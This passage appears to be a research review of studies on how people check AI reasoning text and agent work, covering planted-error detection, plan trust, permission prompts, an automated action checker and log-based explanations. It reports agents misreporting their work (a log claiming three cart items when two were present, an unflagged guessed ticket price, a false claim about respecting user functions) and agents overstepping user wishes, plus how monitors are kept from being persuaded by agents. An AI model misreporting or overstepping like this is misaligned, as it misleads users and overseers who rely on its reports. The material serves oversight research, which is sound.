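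Many participants said they used the rationales to check the model's logic, and some described going through the steps looking for mistakes. They accepted answers with flawed rationales less often, which suggests that some of them did check. But every participant saw a rationale or could open one, so we don't know how they would have done with the answers alone. It made no significant difference whether the rationale appeared immediately, after a delay or only on request. However, each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

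### Finding errors and liking the format

People are much better at spotting errors when the text is short and they have been asked to look for them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people examined GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logical problems, presented in six formats. The researchers took solutions with correct answers and planted one error in some of them. Participants had to say which step, if any, contained an error.

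| Format | Named as favourite | False alarms on correct text | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

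Lim and colleagues emphasise that the formats people liked differed from those that helped them find errors. The plan was the most popular format, but people located only 57.1% of the errors in it, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step reasoning. However, the plan led by only 13 votes to 11, and people did well with the subproblems, which were as popular as plain reasoning. The results therefore suggest that popularity is an unreliable guide to usefulness, but they do not show that people prefer the wrong formats.

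The false-alarm rates are even less reliable, because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would match two false alarms in 26 judgements and five in 24.

The task was also easier than checking a real answer. The solutions averaged about four steps, and participants saw all six versions of the same problem, some with errors and some without. Participants could find the planted error by noticing that one version had a different figure from the others, without following the reasoning.

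In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked four groups of 25 people to rate explanations of answers to questions about which events overlapped in time. The explanations included raw reasoning text from DeepSeek R1, the model in the exam study. This text scored about 3.4 out of 5 on measures such as how easily readers could follow it. Summaries of the same text scored about 4.5, and correct steps written by a simple program scored higher still. Readers found R1's text the most mentally demanding, rating it 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the summaries. The researchers report significance tests only for R1's text against the program's steps, and R1's text did worse on every measure.

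Nobody in that study had to decide whether an answer was right, so a low rating doesn't show that the text was bad evidence. The exam study suggests that it needn't be. There too, people rated R1's raw text the least helpful of the explanations, but their accuracy with it was as high as with any other format. (R1's text wasn't written for readers in any case. When Bhambri and colleagues used the explanations to train other models, R1's text gave the most accurate results for three models out of four.)

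### Tracing one step to another

To learn why a model gave an answer, a reader needs to know which parts of the reasoning text led to which, not just check each step. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can do this, with 80 participants and 50 questions about the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3 on simple arithmetic problems.

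In one study, researchers deleted one sentence from a model's reasoning, kept the rest, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence had a different meaning, they counted the deleted one as an influence on it. They then showed participants the original later sentence, the version generated without the influence, and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was the influence. Participants picked the right one 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

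In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the reasoning text later says "Each sprint is 60 meters". The earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" mattered to that later sentence. Another earlier sentence restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and deleting it made no difference, even though it looks like the obvious source.

The distance also appears in the original question, so the model still has it after the deletion. Removing one sentence at a time cannot detect the influence of information that appears twice. The deleted "Hmm" may have affected only the order in which the model set out its work, which few readers would care about. The 29% therefore means that people couldn't identify this particular kind of cause from the text, even with a strong hint and the prospect of a bonus, not that they misunderstood the arithmetic.

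### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict between these findings arises because the tasks required people to read reasoning text in different ways. Most of Lim and colleagues' task required checking whether each step was true and followed from the others, and people did this well when the text was short. In Levy and colleagues' task, people had to work out what led the model to its answer, and they did hardly better than chance. An argument can still give grounds for judging an answer even if it had nothing to do with how the model found it, just as a proof can be valid even if its author guessed the theorem first and invented the proof afterwards.

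People located 95.5% of the planted errors in plain four-step solutions but accepted 54% of R1's wrong answers to exam problems, probably because R1's solutions were longer and the problems harder. Planted errors also tend to conflict with the correct text around them, while a model may carry its own mistake through consistently to the end, leaving no conflict for a reader to notice.

The hardest conflict to resolve is over full reasoning text. It went with better judgements in the exam study and worse scores in the LSAT study. One possible explanation is that the text helps people who can't check an answer independently, and gets in the way of those who can. Before each problem in the exam study, participants said whether they could solve it. Palod and colleagues report how accurately each group then judged the AI's answers:

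| Participant's view of the problem | Answer alone | Full reasoning text | Summary | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it given time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best without any explanation and much worse with the full text. The others did better with the full text than without it. The LSAT study fits this pattern. Its participants could often find the answer themselves, and they did worse with the full text but not with a summary. In the exam study, the summary also did no noticeable harm to people who knew the answer.

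This evidence is only suggestive. The groups are small and self-selected, and Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for this split. The LSAT result also has the problem of the different model.

General expertise doesn't seem to make much difference. Levy and colleagues found that people did about equally badly whatever their education or experience with AI. In the LSAT study, the 39 people who had taken the real test scored slightly lower than the rest. People who said they carefully planned and monitored their own thinking when working with AI were, if anything, a little more likely to overestimate their scores. Whether the reader can settle the particular question may matter more.

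Fernandes and colleagues recommend that interfaces ask people for their own reasoning before showing them the AI's. This is plausible, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. In the exam study, participants who said they knew the answer had to write it down before they saw the AI's, and they still did worse with the full text. In the LSAT study, the researchers hid the AI's answer behind a button for one group to encourage independent thought, and that group had the lowest scores. A proper test of the recommendation would give everyone the same text and ask only some of them to commit to an answer first, which neither study did.

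## How people check the work of agents that act

In the exam and LSAT studies, people judged one answer at a time and knew that this was their task. An agent's user has to review a plan, dozens of actions, screenshots and a final report, and usually started the agent so they could do something else while it ran.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent behind the aquarium example, with 12 participants in each. All worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents, so they were probably better at checking its work than most users.

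### Errors that people miss with the full record in front of them

In the opening study, each participant gave the agent three jobs at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could see the whole record on screen, and they could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

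Ten of the 12 completed aquarium tasks ended with a wrong answer. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed the estimate, but none of them found the correct figure. Five of the ten completed recipe lists were also wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to a section whose heading was visible.

The pizza task went wrong in only one of nine attempts. In that attempt, the user had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The user believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. Magentic-UI describes the agent's actions in words, and that description is much weaker evidence of what was in the cart than the cart itself, which was open on the same screen.

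Many participants looked mainly at the final result, or opened the details only when something in the result seemed unlikely. Checking this way would catch a reported saving of $4,000, but not a saving reported as $140 that should have been $120. Others saw a problem and did nothing about it. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

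### How a reasonable process misleads

Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. The *citation* display was a short written justification with links to screenshots. The *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions. The researchers prepared all three by hand and kept the full record available beside them.

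Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, then judged finished tasks. They could answer that the output was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they had too little information to tell. For some tasks, "too little information" was the right answer.

| Display | Right verdicts on wrong outputs | Right verdicts on correct outputs | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
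| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

When people accepted a wrong output, they often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct".

A process looks reasonable when its steps are the ones a sensible person would take. Agents are good at choosing such steps but usually go wrong in carrying them out. In the aquarium example, the plan is to find the prices and compare the cost of four visits. An agent that finds the $25 youth price follows that plan, and so does an agent that makes up a price of $30. The process looks reasonable in both cases, so looking reasonable is very weak evidence that the work is correct (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The flowchart probably did worst because it showed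 which steps the agent took but very little about how well each one went.

Looking at the process can expose a missing step. One participant correctly rejected a list of hikes supposedly recommended by people with kids, because they noticed that the agent never checked whether the reviewers had kids. People also struggled without the process. They went back to the full record eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

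A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people an assistant for everyday tasks such as booking flights and exchanging currency. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

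About half of the participants, 127 people, could not edit the plans. On average across the published rates, this group trusted the flawed plans about as often as the perfect ones, roughly 87% of the time.

Some of that trust was reasonable, since a flawed plan can still work. In fully automatic runs, one of the flawed plans led to the right result 78% of the time. One of the perfect plans did so only 6% of the time, because the agent kept choosing an unsuitable itinerary. The clearest failure was in a currency task, where the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one and failed every time. Between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it.

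Across all six tasks, neither editing the plans nor approving or correcting each action during the run made a significant difference to success or to how well people's trust matched the quality of the work. Both made the job more demanding. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but people also damaged plans that had been fine, and success on a task about setting alarms fell from around 92% to around 79%. Approving or correcting each action was more useful on the itinerary task, where it raised success from about 5% to 22%.

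GPT-3.5-turbo is a very old model, and a current agent would make fewer of these mistakes. But the current agent's plans would presumably look at least as reasonable, so its remaining mistakes may be no easier to spot.

Professional developers also judge agents by their plans. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, nearly all of whom used coding agents several times a week. Several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent went on to do. One looked only at the plan and the result, saying, "I don't care what it does in between". In the comparison of plans with logs described earlier, however, coding agents left out more than a quarter of their planned steps on average.

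### A clearer display that made people surer of their mistakes

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight outputs, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half of the outputs in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per output and could search the web.

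The new interface cut the average time people took to reject a wrong output from 271 seconds to 230. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 73% to 77%, which is 35 correct verdicts out of 48 compared with 37. The published averages fit only one set of underlying counts:

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
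| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct output (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The whole improvement with the new display came from two correct outputs that people no longer rejected. The display didn't help them catch any more errors.

More worryingly, the new display removed a difference in people's confidence ratings. With the standard display, they felt noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong output than when they accepted a correct one, and they could have treated that doubt as a reason to look again.

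The marks beside the requirements may partly explain why participants missed errors. The researchers based the marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The tick made the agent's claim look independently checked but added no evidence for it. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed the error elsewhere.

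Samples this small can't support precise estimates. The effect on accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have made people less accurate or much more accurate. Even the gain in speed is uncertain, because its interval includes zero (−1.54 to 0.12). The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88), and this was one of several comparisons.

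The ranking of the three earlier displays is no more certain. The gap between 9 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23 could easily be chance, and each display was tested on different tasks. For example, one wrong answer shown with the specification was that no gym near a park in Manhattan offers early-morning classes, which people might doubt in any format. Ten failures in 12 attempts at the aquarium question are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 52% to 98%. All 12 attempts also used that same question, which the researchers had designed with the agent's weaknesses in mind.

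The finding that experienced users can miss errors of this kind, even with the whole record available, does carry over. The explanation about reasonable processes is also fairly credible, because He and colleagues found the same pattern with 20 times as many people.

### Checks that could not have found the defect

Programmers can run an agent's code as well as read its account of the work, which ought to make checking easier. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the tests didn't detect. The researchers noted in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

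Participants had to get the tests to pass before moving on, so they could hardly ignore a visible defect. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but much of it couldn't have revealed the problem. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

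The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes, such as editing the code directly. The largest loss came when people ran a general check, or asked the agent to "check" its own code, without deciding what might be wrong with it. An action log can accurately record that a test passed, but the supplied tests passed with or without the silent defects, so a pass was no evidence about whether those defects were present (a likelihood ratio of 1).

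Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, but their eye movements didn't reliably show who was checking well. People made fewer and smaller eye movements on tasks where they fixed the defect, but these differences disappeared or reversed among the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Time was a better sign. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into making the fix. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

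A recent failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, compared with 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Approving an agent's actions one by one

Some products ask for the user's permission before each risky action. This spares users from searching a long record afterwards, but it requires them to make many small decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a perfectly attentive user might approve just as many, and the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

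The same announcement describes a more informative experiment, for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model reviews the actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

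Anthropic has a clear interest in this result, because it published the figures to justify making auto mode the default and it sells agents that are more useful when nobody has to interrupt them. The testers had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Developers guarding their own databases might well refuse more than 13.6%.

The announcement also doesn't state how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in that study, even though a checker that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real commands from the company's own staff's sessions and missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The gap between the checker and the testers is large enough that some of it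 is probably real. Still, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

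The checker, which is a model, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. When Anthropic's engineers put both the explanations and the results back in, the checker did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped. People may react differently to the added information.

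Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This is compatible with the finding that people trust flawed and perfect plans equally, because users can judge whether a plan is what they want even if they can't tell whether it would work. They may also reject plans more often because a plan arrives once, at a natural pause, whereas permission prompts repeatedly interrupt people who have already approved many of them.

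### What makes people check

Checking isn't always worth the trouble. A check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the work contains an error, d is the chance that the check will find it, L is the loss that finding it would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. For the aquarium family, L is at most $20, since they should buy the passes either way. If p and d are both 0.5, the check is worth $5, and plenty of sensible people wouldn't spend ten minutes reading a log for that.

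Checking an agent's work takes effort, which puts some people off. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that reading an agent's code takes longer than reading their own, and that they have to review it again after every correction. They rarely watched an agent at work, and most never deliberately read its reasoning text. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also skipped the displayed reasoning or stopped reading it. One said that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". People also avoid permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off.

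The burden of checking depends partly on when it happens. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end. But too many confirmations bring back the problem with permission prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends a middle course, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together.

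Higher stakes make people more willing to check an agent's work, but not necessarily better at it. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo. A participant in the Python study admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. In the study by He and colleagues, people who saw more risk in a task trusted the plan less (a rank correlation of −0.29), but perceived risk had no correlation with whether their trust in the execution was correct.

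Past success, by contrast, makes people check less. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an earlier set of interviews. It is rational to lower one's estimate of p after a run of good results, but people then get less practice at checking, so they may be worse at it when an error does come. Researchers on automation have long called it an irony that the more capable a system is, the harder it is for a person to step in reliably.

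**Expertise.** Knowing the subject seems to help people check an agent's work, but experience with such tools doesn't. In the Python study, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the trend matters more than the exact rates. Experience with agents made no difference in that study. In He and colleagues' study, participants with more experience of automated assistants were slightly worse at judging whether a task had gone well.

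Developers nevertheless relied on agents most readily in areas they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit". This follows from the formula, because a check has little value to someone who is unlikely to find the error. The work a user understands least may therefore get no useful check. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is good evidence only if the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

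People can't check a result until they have decided what counts as correct, and Magentic-UI's users often decided as they went along. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed that the youth price was a guess each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or the weekend price. One of the three also received only five of the six tuna recipes, noticed, and decided that five was "probably good enough".

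Some developers deal with this by writing a detailed specification and agreeing on tests before the agent writes any code. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if the specification and tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. But a written goal isn't sufficient. The Python programmers missed most of the silent defects even though they had a full list of requirements that they could reopen at any time.

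A specification also can't settle choices that nobody foresaw, such as what to do if a website doesn't list a youth price. This is why users of the requirements display particularly liked its list of assumptions, and two of them used it to find errors. A family that reads "assumed a youth price of $30" knows which figure to look up. But in these studies, the researchers had gone through the records and written out the assumptions by hand.

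## Explanations rebuilt from the log, with evidence for each claim

A product would have to list an agent's assumptions automatically, preferably without relying on the agent's report, which may leave them out. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds an explanation from the record of a finished run. Whenever the software marks a claim as supported, it has to cite the line in the record that supports it.

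### From goal to labels

The software first sorts the record into the user's request, tool inputs, tool outputs, reflections (reasoning text), errors and the final response. It keeps tool inputs apart from tool outputs because the agent wrote the inputs.

A language model then splits the user's goal into requirements that a reader could check one at a time. Some concern content, such as a price the answer has to include, and others concern form, such as a word limit. For each requirement *r* at each step *t*, the software records three yes-or-no values:

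- β is 1 if the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled.
- ε_int is 1 if the agent's own text, meaning its reflections and tool inputs, supports the requirement.
- ε_ext is 1 if something the environment returned supports it.

β describes behaviour and makes no claim about belief. An agent that stops looking for a price and starts calculating with one is acting as if the price were settled, whatever is going on inside the model.

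A language model proposes the values and must cite a line of the record for every 1. An ordinary program rejects citations to lines that don't exist or are of the wrong type, such as a tool input offered as external evidence. An optional further check tests whether the cited line entails the requirement. Without an acceptable citation, the value stays at 0.

The same program then assigns a label, which depends only on the three values:

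γ(r) = f(β, ε_int, ε_ext)

Here are the eight labels, with invented examples about the youth price:

| β | ε_int | ε_ext | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Fully Grounded | The ticket page gives $25. The agent notes this and uses it. |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Self Grounded | The agent writes that the price is $30 and uses it. No page gives a price. |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally Grounded | The ticket page gives $25. The agent uses it without comment. |
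| 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine Gap | The agent finds no price and tells the user so. |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded | The agent's total assumes $30, a figure that appears nowhere in the record. |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Missed Internal Evidence | The agent has written down a price but goes on searching for one. |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed External Evidence | The ticket page gives $25, but the agent reports that it found no price. |
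| 0 | 1 | 1 | Missed Recognition | The page gives $25 and the agent notes it, then searches again anyway. |

Vineis and colleagues call the first four labels concordant, because the agent's behaviour matches the available evidence, and call the last four mismatches. Finally, a language model turns the labelled steps into prose and is instructed to mention only what the structured report contains.

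### The guessed youth price

Suppose the requirements include "find the price of a day ticket for the five-year-old". The aquarium agent assumed $30 and used it in its calculation, so β is 1. The environment had returned no price, so ε_ext is 0. The label therefore depends on ε_int.

The assumption is a reflection, and reflections count as internal evidence. If the software accepts it, the guess is labelled Self Grounded and joins the concordant group. A strict entailment check might reject the assumption, since assuming a price doesn't establish it, and the label would then be Ungrounded, which is a mismatch. The published rules don't specify which would happen.

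Worse, the rules may favour the less candid agent. If the agent had written "The youth price is $30", the sentence would appear to satisfy the requirement and could pass even a strict check. If the product had withheld the reasoning text, the software would have had no internal evidence and would correctly have labelled the guess Ungrounded.

A tool can also make a guess look better supported than it is. The agents that Vineis and colleagues tested had a calculator. If the aquarium agent had used a calculator to work out 2 × 40 + 30, the result, 110, would have come from the environment. A requirement such as "work out the cost of one visit" might then count as externally supported, even though the calculator had only done arithmetic on a guess.

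So a concordant label means only that the agent acted consistently with something in the record, which is a much weaker claim than that it had good grounds. An agent that told the family it couldn't find the youth price would be labelled Genuine Gap, which is also concordant. The concordant group therefore includes both an honest admission and an undisclosed guess.

The individual labels are more useful than the groups. The Self Grounded label still means that nothing outside the model supported the figure, which should count as a warning for a ticket price. A sensible rule would require external evidence for such facts and accept the agent's own text for arithmetic on figures that already have support. The software could easily apply this rule because it already separates the two kinds of evidence.

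All this assumes that the youth price has its own requirement. In the experiments, a model wrote the whole list of requirements from the user's question before examining the run. The family asked only how much they would save, so the list might not mention a youth price, and the guess would then have no label. The method allows the software to add requirements as the run proceeds, but Vineis and colleagues didn't test that option.

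### How closely the explanations match the record

Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 runs in which three agents answered questions from GAIA and HotpotQA, two standard test sets. For comparison, they had the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fill in the structured report in one go and, separately, write an explanation directly from the raw record.

A human annotator built the structured report by hand for 32 runs. The score is the share of the annotator's entries that the software reproduced without any mistake. The full method scored 0.816, and the model working in one go scored 0.061.

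That gap overstates the difference between the methods. The model had to fill in an elaborate form designed for the other method, and a single error made a whole entry count as wrong, so a score of 0.061 doesn't mean that 94% of its statements about the run were false. The other method's score of 0.816 is more informative, and it means that nearly a fifth of the entries were wrong by this strict standard. That method did worst, at 0.644, on eight runs from an outside collection whose records consist mainly of the agent's reasoning and show no explicit tool calls. Eight runs are too few to explain the drop, but a method that depends on separating the agent's words from the environment's could well do poorly on such records.

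People and an AI judge then rated the written explanations. These are the shares whose overall quality each of them rated positively:

| How the explanation was produced | Explanations rated by both | Human | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 32 | 97% | 91% |
| Same final step, but a report filled in by the model in one go | 31 | 55% | 68% |
| Written directly from the raw record | 23 | 22% | 83% |

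Human raters strongly favoured the full method. They judged 46% of the direct explanations unfaithful to the record, but none of those from the full method. The AI judge was far too lenient on the direct explanations and caught only 3 of the 18 that the human raters marked as poor overall. On a larger set of 416 pairs, it preferred the full method in 206 and the direct explanation in one, and rated the rest equal. Since it so rarely noticed a poor direct explanation, the explanations in many of those ties may differ in quality.

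The direct method also failed to produce any explanation for 99 of the 548 runs, even after 20 attempts, while the full method never failed. The results show that the explanations describe the record well. But nobody had to use an explanation to decide whether the agent's answer was right, so the evaluation didn't test whether explanations help people accept sound work and reject unsound work.

### Finding defects with the help of the log

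A log is worth consulting only if it reveals something the finished work doesn't. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with automated code review in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*. Three coding agents each attempted 113 programming tasks. A language model compared the resulting 339 pieces of code with reference solutions the agents hadn't seen, and wrote 882 comments on problems. The researchers then measured how many of these problems a reviewing agent found.

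| What the reviewer had | All problems found | Problems that explain a failed task |
|---|---|---|
| Code change and repository only | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| The same, plus the agent's and user's messages | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| The same, plus questions linked to log entries | 30.4% | 40.4% |

Giving the reviewer the full log raised the overall rate only to 25.9%. The reviewer opened about a tenth of the text, as a person probably would.

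To write the linked questions, the reviewer read the log before looking at the code. In each question, the reviewer had to cite log entries, separate observations from interpretations, and propose a specific check. For instance, the reviewer could point to a test that had failed and then passed after a repair, and ask whether the repair also worked in a related case.

An agent's text, faithful or not, can also help a reviewer who treats it as a list of claims to test. One agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects and lets developers supply their own conversion functions, and wrote that its new code would still respect those functions. A reviewer with the log tested this by supplying a function that always returned 999, and the new code returned 1. The agent's statement was false, but it gave the reviewer something specific to test. This may be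 why the messages did so well by themselves, even though they omit the structured record of tool calls and results.

The comparison has a serious flaw, however, because the reviewers who saw only the code didn't receive a description of the task, while all the others did, as part of the log. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing what the code was supposed to do. Another group of reviewers, given the code and the task description but not the rest of the log, would have shown how much. The figures for failed tasks also rest on just 51 comments.

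Luo and colleagues don't report how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong. Reviewers given the linked questions raised 1,994 problems in total, about as many as the 1,945 raised by reviewers with only the code, so the gain didn't come from making more comments. Their reviews cost more, at a median of $1.13 to $2.06 each instead of $0.36 to $0.56. The gain was only under 3 percentage points when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed code it had written. Perhaps that code had subtler defects, or the model tended to miss the same defects when reviewing as it had when writing.

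### Displaying the log to people

People also need some help reading logs. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of coding agents questioned the reliability of agent-written summaries and preferred displays based on observable actions. The researchers built VibeTrace, which shows a run as a chart of its actions, with failed ones in red. Users can click an action to see its inputs and outputs.

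Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, half of them with VibeTrace and half with the coding tool's ordinary log. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it. With VibeTrace, people got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

This is good evidence that a clear display helps people find failures that the software has detected. The aquarium run has no such failures. The search for a youth price worked properly and returned no pages, so nothing in the chart would be red.

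Users of VibeTrace may still go back to a summary. One user asked an agent to compare two interface designs and saw three actions marked red as errors. The user clicked on each, then opened the last step to read a summary of what had gone wrong. Having seen the errors first, the user could at least compare the summary with them.

In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) had a model classify each failure, explain its cause and suggest a fix. Ten developers identified the cause 42% of the time from the raw log, 68% with an explanation from a general chatbot and 89% with Joshi's structured explanation. For ten people in non-technical jobs, the figures were 18%, 52% and 76%. Unlike the aquarium family, the participants already knew that the agent had failed, and each saw only one failure in each format.

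The classifier was right about 26 of 32 failures, but Joshi had derived the categories from those same failures, so it may do worse on new ones. Developers' confidence rose from 3.2 out of 7 with the raw log to 6.1 with the structured explanation. If the classifier gets about one failure in five wrong, some readers will presumably be confident about the wrong cause.

### Verifying through explanations or through sources

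When an explanation points to its evidence, readers can either trust the prose or open the evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared these options by asking 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a model's explanation.

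Accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, and these figures didn't differ significantly. But most answers were right, so someone who accepts too much can still score well. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

F = (0.3 + share of all answers accepted − accuracy) ÷ 0.6

which gives these approximate results:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Seconds per correct verdict |
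|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 3.5 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 4.4 | 33 |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 25 |

People who saw the explanation judged quickly but missed well over half of the errors. They were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers, according to the researchers' own test. The three paragraphs saved time without making people worse at this.

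The experiment tested explanations under unfavourable conditions, though. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants therefore mistook one-sided arguments for independent checks, and they couldn't open the article.

When people can open the evidence as well, explanations seem to do less harm. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong, with two evidence documents a click away. People followed the wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. These differences weren't significant. But only 55% to 57% of those who had an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with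 83% of those who didn't. Explanations thus replaced some of the reading, without measurable harm in this case. (People chose between using the verdict and doing more research, so it cost them little to be cautious.)

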